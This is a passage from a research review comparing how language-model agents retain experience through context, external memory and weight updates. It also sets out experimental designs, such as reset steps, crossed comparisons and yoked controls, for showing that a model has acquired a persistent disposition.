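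An effect of the lesson text is more plausible in another registered comparison. The adapter trained on actions, reasoning and lessons succeeded 11 percentage points more often than one trained on only actions and reasoning, 26 episodes against 15. The difference was not significant by the registered standard, and its interval ran from slightly below zero to 22 points.

Retrieval had a much larger effect. The adapter that had succeeded in 15 episodes succeeded in 49 when Tu attached the external memory to it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the 34-point gain came from the retrieved material. Tu had not registered this comparison as a main test and labels it exploratory. The registered test compared the same 49 successes with the 26 of the adapter trained on lesson text, a difference of 23 points with an interval from 9.6 to 35.3. This confirmatory test is better protected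 against choosing a comparison after seeing the results, but its two conditions differed in both adapter and memory access. The exploratory comparison isolates the effect of retrieval better, although it starts from the adapter with the lowest score.

Tu later registered predictions for the other three adapters, then attached the same memory to them. Their successes rose from 25, 26 and 19 to 53, 53 and 55. The base model succeeded in 48 episodes with the memory and no adapter. The benefit of retrieval therefore did not depend on a particular adapter, and the adapters added nothing detectable once the memory was available, although the original adapter could still have contributed up to about 15 points.

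At test time the model received lesson text and images from past episodes, but the training targets contained only the gist of the lessons in words. Tu did not test text and images separately, so the images may account for some of the advantage.

Results on a second, harder reaching task were inconclusive. The same weights succeeded in 14 episodes without the memory and 20 with it. The interval for this 6-point difference runs from −4.5 to +16.4, so the memory may have had no effect or a moderate one. The memory for this task contained few successes, and Tu suggests that retrieval needs more of them to help.

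### Average and situation-specific corrections

Tu explains the first task's results by distinguishing an average correction from one that depends on the situation. If, for example, an uncorrected arm stops 18 centimetres short of the cube in half of the episodes and 6 centimetres short in the other half, the average correction is 12 centimetres. Applying that correction every time leaves the arm 6 centimetres short in half of the episodes and 6 centimetres too far in the rest. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the arm fails every time, even though its average error is now zero. It succeeds every time if the correction, 18 or 6 centimetres, is chosen according to the scene.

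To look for this difference, Tu measured the first sideways movement the model proposed in each episode, in units of 0.45 centimetres. The average was −23.5 for the teacher without its memory and −15.8 for the teacher with it. All four adapters averaged between −15.8 and −18.2, close to the teacher with its memory. Training had therefore moved the teacher's average correction into the weights of all four, including the adapter that learned from actions alone.

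With retrieval, the average shifted further, to −7.1, and the movements varied more from one episode to the next. More variation could mean less precise control. The four later runs give better evidence, because in all of them the first movement tended to be larger when the scene required a larger one, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.49. None of the adapters showed this pattern without the external memory.

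A network's output depends on its input, so its weights can encode a rule that gives a different correction for each scene. Tu's argument that weights can only approximate a situation-specific correction with a constant one is therefore too strong as a general rule. Snell and colleagues showed something similar with numbered tasks, where a student model learned which instructions applied to which number once its training mixed them properly. Tu's adapters learned from 992 examples of good steps, along with 1,799 poor ones in a later stage, and Tu accepts that more data or a larger adapter might have given a different result. The distinction between constant and situation-specific corrections describes what this training transferred, and other researchers can test it.

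### What later tasks do to each channel

Catastrophic forgetting also affects agents that learn one kind of task after another. Bi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on expert demonstrations from a simulated science laboratory, then on household tasks, and then on online shopping. With weight updates alone, the model's science score was 54.0 out of 100 after the first stage but fell to 24.6 after the last, below the untrained model's score of about 37.6.

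An agent that combined weight updates, an external memory of strategies and replay of old demonstrations scored 52.4 on science both after the first stage and at the end. The version with weight updates alone lacked both the memory and the replay, so the comparison doesn't show which of them preserved the skill. The agent with external memory and no training avoided the large losses but improved little. It scored 43.4 on the shopping task, slightly below the untrained model's 45.7.

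*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports catastrophic forgetting in agents that update their weights by supervised training while they play. The agents play generated text games with unfamiliar objects and rules, in which an item dropped early on may be needed much later. A short-term memory helped these agents but did not prevent the forgetting. Both studies used supervised training, which other experiments have found to cause more forgetting than on-policy training, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of weight updates.

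### Why the results differ

Two other comparisons from 2026 complicate the ranking further. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, *CLaaS*, by Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, found that weight updates did better than in-context learning on a test of instruction-following under adversarial conditions. Wu and colleagues, in a study Tu describes, gave agents that operated graphical interfaces the same items of experience through either fine-tuning or prompts. Procedures and facts about the current state worked better in the context, while general lessons and locators, which identify elements on a screen, worked better in the weights. Tu found the opposite for lessons.

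The results differ partly because the tasks differ. Wu and colleagues found that the better channel depended on how often an item recurred and whether its use depended on the current state. An item that recurs often and applies the same way each time is a good candidate for the weights. The robot's lessons had to be adjusted to each scene, so a result about general lessons for using software may not extend to them. The ranking also changed within one study, where GRPO alone did slightly better than the best context policy on database repairs but much worse in the other three environments.

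The form of the feedback also matters. With an earlier attempt in context, Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents could read every action and what followed from it. GRPO used the same attempts, but with only a single reward for each as its training signal. Fang and colleagues trained their adapters with much richer feedback, from a teacher that could read the facts and supplied probabilities for every token of the student's answer.

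Weight updates may also need more experience. A record can help on the next task, whereas a single weight update usually changes behaviour only a little. The database series, in which GRPO caught up with the context, had about twice as many tasks as the others. This fits the idea that weights benefit from longer experience, though the database tasks also differed in other ways. Fang and colleagues trained each adapter on 1,800 sampled answers per session, so their strong result for weights required a lot of practice on a small amount of information.

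How researchers prepare the experience can change the result for either channel. When facts were trained into the weights, distillation scored 23 points higher than supervised training on the same facts. Placing full records in the context raised success on Mirtaheri and colleagues' laboratory tasks from 15.6% to 53.2%. Bi and colleagues instead stored short outlines of expert strategies in an external memory, which raised the average score on a wider range of tasks from the same laboratory only from about 37.6 to 38.3. The studies used different models and scoring rules, so the form of the records is only one possible reason for the gap. Still, a poor result with one kind of note or one training method is weak evidence about the channel as a whole.

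### Costs and practical differences

Fang and colleagues also counted the tokens each kind of memory used. Their adapters and their retrieval system both started from the same extracted facts. Preparing practice questions for the adapters took a further 76.5 million input tokens, not counting the training itself, while organising the text records took 19.6 million.

The adapters then needed about 74 input tokens per question, compared with about 380 for retrieval and more than 230,000 for the extracted facts in full. The researchers estimated that the adapters would make up for their extra preparation after about 600 questions compared with reading everything, but only after roughly 100,000 compared with retrieval. Although the adapters used fewer input tokens than retrieval, they took slightly more computing time to answer all the questions in this experiment, at 1.0 GPU-hours compared with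 0.9.

The adapters were also harder to inspect. A developer can read a text record to see whether it contains a salary, but has to check an adapter by prompting the model and judging its outputs. The table shows these differences when each channel is used alone.

| | Context | External memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | Almost none, since the text is already there | Usually moderate, for extracting and updating records | High, for preparing data and training |
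| Cost per use | Grows with the length of the history | A search, plus the retrieved text | No history to read, though software may have to load an adapter |
| Capacity | The size of the context window | Large storage, but only retrieved records can affect an answer | A fixed number of parameters that old and new learning share |
| Inspection | Direct reading | Direct reading of text records | Mainly by testing behaviour |
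| Deletion | Remove the text and anything derived from it | Remove the record and anything derived from it | Discarding an adapter removes all its training, but a single fact has no separate entry to delete |
| Forgetting | Sudden, when text no longer fits | Missed searches and outdated records | Often gradual, as later training changes the same weights |
| Behaviour after a context reset | Returns to what it was before the history | Returns to what it was until software retrieves a record | Keeps whatever change the training produced and later training has not removed |

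## What must be shown before claiming a persistent disposition

An adapter can raise a model's score even after the context is cleared, and an external memory can do so a week later. Neither result proves that the model has acquired a persistent disposition, because a change that remains after a context reset can have several other causes. Researchers can exclude most of them by running the parts of a test in the right order and adding a few comparisons.

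### Performance and learning

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people and animals. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or immediately after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer to other situations.

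Learning can occur without any visible change in performance. In a 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, Tolman and Honzik placed rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end of the maze, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the second. Its errors then dropped at once to about the level of the first group, so the rats must have learned a good deal about the maze before they had a reason to show it. Performance can also improve without much learning. Practising one skill many times in a row usually produces quick gains, but spreading the practice out usually works better in the long run.

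By this standard, a frozen model that cooperates more while it can read its past rewards has changed only its performance. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* describes three tests that help separate performance from learning in people. The first, given right after practice, may pick up temporary effects. A retention test comes hours or days later, when those effects have had time to wear off. A transfer test measures the skill in a new situation.

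Language models need a different retention test from people, because waiting has no effect on stored weights. Clearing the context removes temporary effects immediately, and further training takes the place of the experiences a person would have during a delay between tests.

### The steps of a test

Suppose a model plays a repeated game in which it can cooperate with a partner or exploit them, and a program rewards it for cooperating. A developer trains a copy of the model on those rewards and wants to know whether the copy has become more cooperative in general. A suitable test has five steps, each of which excludes a rival explanation:

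1. Measure a baseline. The original model takes every test that the trained copy will take at the end, with the same prompts. This excludes the possibility that the model was already cooperative, or that a change of format produced the difference.
2. Give the experience. The developer trains one copy on the rewards and gives a comparison copy the same amount of training without the link between actions and rewards. This excludes changes that almost any training would cause.
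3. Reset every other channel. The developer clears the prompt, any cached results and any external memory. If the final test involves more training, the optimiser also needs a reset. This is the software that calculates weight updates, and it often keeps running averages of earlier ones. The reset excludes a leak.
4. Add unrelated training. This excludes a tendency so fragile that the next ordinary update would remove it.
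5. Test the copy on new tasks, with new wordings and new partners. This excludes a memorised answer, a reaction to the name of the game and a habit that applies to only one partner.

The prompt format matters in the first step because it can change a score substantially. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that two Qwen base models did much worse on mathematics problems when the prompt used the official chat template. A researcher who used the template before training and left it out afterwards could mistake the higher score for learning.

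*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) provides a useful design for the last step. Its prompts never named the game and called the two actions "blue" and "yellow". Each player got 3 points if both chose blue and 1 point if both chose yellow. If they chose differently, the player who chose yellow got 4 points and the other got none. In one condition, the model faced the same partner for 100 rounds. In another, the prompt said that the partner would change and gave no history with any particular partner. If a copy still cooperated more than the original model in both conditions, it could not be relying on the word "cooperate" or on one partner's reputation.

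The new tasks need to come after both the reset and the unrelated training. If a researcher tests them before the reset, the history may still be producing the behaviour, as it did in the experiments on emergent misalignment in context. If they come before the unrelated training, the results show how widely the tendency applied at first but not how much of it lasted.

### Crossing the weights with the history

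A crossed design measures the original and the updated weights both with and without the history. In this invented example, the numbers are percentages of cooperative choices:

| | No history in the prompt | History in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 40 | 76 |
| Updated weights | 49 | 79 |

With the original weights, the history adds 36 percentage points, and a complete reset would remove all of them. With no history in the prompt, the updated weights add 9 points. The retention fraction is (49 − 40) / (76 − 40) = 0.25, so the updated weights retain a quarter of the change the history produced.

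A researcher who measured only two of these cells could easily misjudge the training. Comparing the original model without the history to the updated model with it gives a rise of 39 points, but the history alone accounts for 36 of them. Comparing the two models only with the history present gives a rise of 3 points, which makes the training look almost useless. The history also adds less to the updated model, 30 points instead of 36, a difference that statisticians call an interaction. It could mean that training made the model less responsive to its history, or that its score had less room to rise.

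Training can also make a model more responsive to a history. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models from seven families with their versions after supervised fine-tuning and after later training on preferences or rewards. They also varied how many past rounds of a game each version could see. A longer visible history lowered average cooperation across six two-action games in every fine-tuned version and every later one. At both stages, the drop was larger than in the pretrained model in six of the seven families.

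A test with an empty context would have missed this change in how the models responded to a record. But the companies that released the models trained them on large mixtures of material, so the comparison cannot link the change to any particular experience.

### What depends on the rewards

Even the 9 points that the weights kept in the invented example need not come from learning that cooperation is rewarded. Training on the text of the game might make cooperative answers more likely whatever the rewards were. A yoked control tests this by using a second copy of the model, which starts from the same weights but receives the first copy's rewards regardless of its own actions.

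Suppose the yoked copy cooperates 46% of the time after the reset. Of the 9 retained points, 6 (46 − 40) appeared without rewards that followed the copy's actions. Only 3 (49 − 46), about 8% of the history's original effect, depended on rewards following actions. The other 6 points are still a real change in the weights, and a developer who only wants to predict how often the model will cooperate can use the 49%. But only the 3 points support a claim that the model learned from the consequences of its actions.

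Chance could easily produce a difference that small. With 1,000 choices from each copy, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. Collecting more choices would reduce the standard error but would not show how much the result varies from one training run to another. Researchers need several independently trained pairs to measure that variation, with each pair counting as one observation.

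Experiments with random rewards show why such a control is necessary. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, while rewards based on correct answers raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward result, a reader might attribute the whole 29.1-point gain to learning which answers were right.

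Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards, or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why. Qwen may have already learned much of the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Other proposed explanations are a side effect of the training algorithm and the strength of the starting model.

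The effect of random rewards also depends on the weights that training starts from. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints (saved stages of the same model's training) on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later one gained 13.7. A yoked copy is therefore a fair control only if it starts from exactly the same weights as the model it is compared with.

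### Schulz's paired copies

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, ran a yoked experiment of this kind, then reset everything except the weights. "Plasticity" here means how fast a model learns from further training.

The design comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. One dog in each pair could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks and had a panel that did nothing. Most of the partners later failed to learn to escape a shock, while the dogs with control learned normally. One weakness of the dog experiments is that the paired dogs were different individuals, whereas two copies of a model can start out identical.

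In the first experiment, Schulz used copies of Qwen3-0.6B and changed only the MLPs in their last four blocks. The copies played a two-turn version of the button game, so each round had four possible answer sequences. Schulz had already trained the starting model to choose B and then A. Each copy then played eight rounds for each of 64 weight updates.

The contingent copy, whose rewards depended on its own answers, received a reward 90% of the time after B then A and 10% of the time after any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty when they began with B, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. Every update also included the same practice on a second game.

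The twins soon behaved differently. Across eight pairs, the contingent copies chose B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while the yoked copies did so in only 634. The yoked copies mostly chose A twice, which avoided the cost.

Schulz then kept only the weights, clearing the prompt, restarting the optimiser and standardising the scale of the trained weights. Standardising the scale matters because some changes of scale leave every answer the same but affect how quickly a network learns.

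Each copy then learned a version of the game with the labels X and Y, in a separate run for each of the four possible sequences. Schulz measured each copy's gain from its own starting level, so starting higher did not count as a gain. The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their twins (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is one hundredth of a unit of expected reward after costs. The difference was positive in all eight pairs.

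On the two targets that repeated the same answer, the contingent copies started out slightly less likely than their twins to give the right sequence. After four updates, they were ahead by about 10 and 12 percentage points. By 16 updates, all the copies had reached about the same level, so the contingent copies learned faster but did not end up better.

The result held in further tests. With eight newly trained starting models, the advantage was 3.02 points and positive for every model. With four starting models based on the larger Qwen3-1.7B, it was 3.90 points. However, the advantage varied by target. In the eight new models, it was only 0.61 points on the sequence A then B, which all the copies had practised in the second game, and the confidence interval included zero.

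### Benefit, harm and practice

A gap between twins could mean that control helped one copy or that the lack of it harmed the other. Schulz therefore trained reference copies that practised the second game but received no rewards in the first. Compared with these reference copies, the contingent copies gained 3.81 points more and the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, with an interval from −0.22 to 1.50 for the yoked copies, so the yoked copies' training did them little or no harm. In the dog experiments, by contrast, the partners did worse than dogs that had never been shocked.

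The contingent copies had also practised answers that differed from their twins'. To see how much this mattered, Schulz trained another set of copies to reproduce the contingent copies' answers in the same order, without the round-by-round rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, close to the contingent copies' gain of 3.81. Most of the benefit in the first experiment could therefore have come from the practised answers.

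The second experiment ruled out that explanation. Schulz wrote the answers for every round in advance, and both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. In each update, two of the eight rounds had the sequence B then A, two rounds earned a reward, and no round carried a cost. The rewards always went to the rounds with B then A in the contingent copy, and to two rounds chosen without regard to the answers in its twin.

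The new task was also less similar to the old one, with three options, three answers in a row and a different prompt format, and the copies learned it from correct answers instead of rewards. Over the first eight updates, the contingent copies' probability of giving the whole correct sequence rose by 8.67 percentage points more than their twins' (95% confidence interval 7.71 to 9.45). The difference was positive in all 16 pairs. The effect was not necessarily twice as large as the 4.02-point one, because the two figures come from different measures, tasks and periods.

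The second experiment is good evidence that the assignment of rewards can matter even when the answers and the number of rewards are the same, but it doesn't show exactly why. The contingent copy's updates always strengthened the same sequence, while its twin's updates kept changing direction. Schulz says that any consistent training might produce the advantage, even without rewards that follow answers. The contingent copies also began the new task 2.92 points ahead. The measured gain excludes this head start, but a higher starting probability can affect how fast the probability rises.

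Both experiments used small models, simple games and a rewarded rule that the model had already learned, and they changed only some of the weights. Larger models in ordinary post-training might respond differently.

### Learning speed and savings

Schulz's results show that a change in how the copies learned remained in the weights after the history was removed. This change did not necessarily affect what the copies tended to do in a new situation, since a copy can learn a new rule faster without preferring any particular action at the start.

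A simplified simulation of the first experiment supports this distinction. Schulz described each copy by its starting answers and its Jacobian, which records how much a small change to each weight would change the probability of each answer. With each copy's own Jacobian, the simulation predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points for the four targets, close to the measured 3.27 to 5.39. When both copies had the starting model's Jacobian and differed only in their starting answers, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. The contingent copies therefore learned faster mainly because each training step moved their answers further in the right direction.

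Schulz also did no unrelated training between the reset and the new task. The change in learning speed outlasted the prompt and the optimiser's records, but we don't know whether it would outlast another round of training.

Psychologists have a related measure called savings, the reduction in effort when someone relearns something. It goes back to Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, first published in 1885, who found that he could relearn a forgotten list faster than he could learn a new one. As a fraction, it is:

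savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

If a model needs 20 updates to learn a rule and 15 to relearn it later, the savings are 5/20, or 25%. *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning* describes the usual experiment, in which a subject learns a response, unlearns it until it no longer appears, and then relearns it under the original conditions.

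Savings (faster relearning) can be misleading if the unlearning is incomplete. In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023) had people reach for targets while the cursor moved at an angle to their hand. After 40 trials with a normal cursor, only about 5% of people's overall adjustment remained. But about 25% of the part that could survive a one-minute pause was still there, so people began relearning with an advantage that the overall measure mostly missed. Returning both measures to baseline took 800 trials.

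People still relearned faster after the 800 trials, but this came from the part of the adjustment that faded within a minute. The part that survived the pause accounted for what they retained a day later. Human reaching is poor evidence about language models, but the experiment shows that faster relearning and long-term retention can have different causes.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured relearning savings in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B by comparing copies with matched histories. In the first history, the model learned an invented fact, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. In the second, it read about both Myrorak and zoridium but never about the link between them. In the third, it learned a wrong answer. Zhou then trained all the copies on the same stream of new facts and, partway through, taught each of them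 the original fact.

Copies that had once learned the fact picked it up faster than those that had only read the two words. The earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, roughly 18% of the updates needed to learn an entirely new fact. Learning a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so familiarity with the question alone does not seem to explain the faster learning.

But the forgetting was only partial, and copies that had learned the fact still gave it a somewhat higher probability before relearning began. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, though the adjustment may have been incomplete. Even a perfect measure of savings would show only that earlier learning affects later learning. The model might still never mention zoridium unless someone taught it the fact again.

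### Why equal answers do not prove equal weights

Two models that give the same answers after a reset may still have weights that differ in ways that affect later learning. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by d returns the input unchanged both when u = 1 and d = 1 and when u = 2 and d = ½. But a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to u² + d², which is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so the second network learns more than twice as fast. Schulz standardised the scale of the weights to exclude this kind of difference.

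Lee, Foote and colleagues created a similar situation with real language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

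A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, then learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. The bilingual model's fast relearning must therefore have come from what its weights had kept from earlier training, which the matched outputs did not show.

Models with equal scores can respond very differently to the same training. Mao and colleagues found two checkpoints of an OLMo model that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

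Researchers also have to decide how close two sets of answers must be to count as equal. Zhou had planned to treat two histories as equivalent if the distance between their answer distributions was below 0.03. But copies with the same history that differed only in the random details of training were about 0.04 apart, so that limit would have counted them as different. Researchers should measure ordinary variation between training runs before they choose a limit.

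Researchers can check a claim that a model was frozen by comparing its weight files from before and after the interaction. If the files are identical, the model has kept nothing in its weights. If they differ, matching answers show only that the two versions behave alike on the prompts tested. More training or a wider set of prompts might still lead them to answer differently.

### A ladder of claims

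Stronger claims about a model's changed behaviour need more evidence. The table starts with the weakest claim.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The model responds to this history | With the same weights and final question, its answers differ between the history and neutral text of similar length |
| The model responds to the rewards in this history | Changing only the rewards changes its behaviour accordingly |
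| The weights have kept part of the experience | After a complete reset, several trained copies differ from the original model by more than copies with unrelated training do |
| The model learned from the consequences of its actions | The change after the reset is larger than in yoked copies |
| The change lasts | It is still there after unrelated training |
| The model has acquired a general, lasting tendency | After a reset and unrelated training, the tendency appears with new tasks, wordings and partners, and the original model lacks it there |

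The hypothetical cooperation experiment could support the third claim if several pairs gave similar results, and the fourth if the 3-point gap between twins was replicated. But if the original and updated models both cooperated 41% of the time in a game with blue and yellow buttons, the training would have changed the model's play in one game without making it more cooperative in general.

A model can acquire a general, lasting tendency from training on a fixed set of texts, not only from the consequences of its actions. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code had broad effects, but showing that they last would require testing the model after further training.

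A claim about learning speed needs its own evidence. Researchers must train the copies again and compare how quickly they improve, as Schulz did, or use a forecast they have checked against real training. Testing how the copies behave before that training cannot replace this comparison.

### Claims about a model and its external memory

Researchers can leave external memory attached when testing a claim about the whole system, but they must remove it when testing a claim about the model alone. If a frozen model cooperated 40% of the time before it had any experience, and afterwards cooperates 70% of the time with its external memory attached but still 40% without it, the 30-point increase is a change in the system, not in the model. It would be a mistake to expect the same increase in another product that used only the model.

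The system still has to pass the other parts of the test. Its baseline is the same model with an empty store. Instead of training the model on unrelated data, researchers can add many sessions on other subjects, which may push the useful record down the search results or replace it. New wordings test both whether the search finds the record and whether the model follows it.

A yoked control system could also write lessons from its own actions but with its twin's rewards, so that its lessons would have the same form and draw on the same number of rewards. If it became just as cooperative, the content of the feedback would not explain the change.

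When a system updates both its weights and its store, researchers can add the store to the crossed design as a third factor and test all eight combinations of original or updated weights, empty or full store, and empty or full context. The effect of the updated weights when the store and context are both empty is the part due to the model alone.
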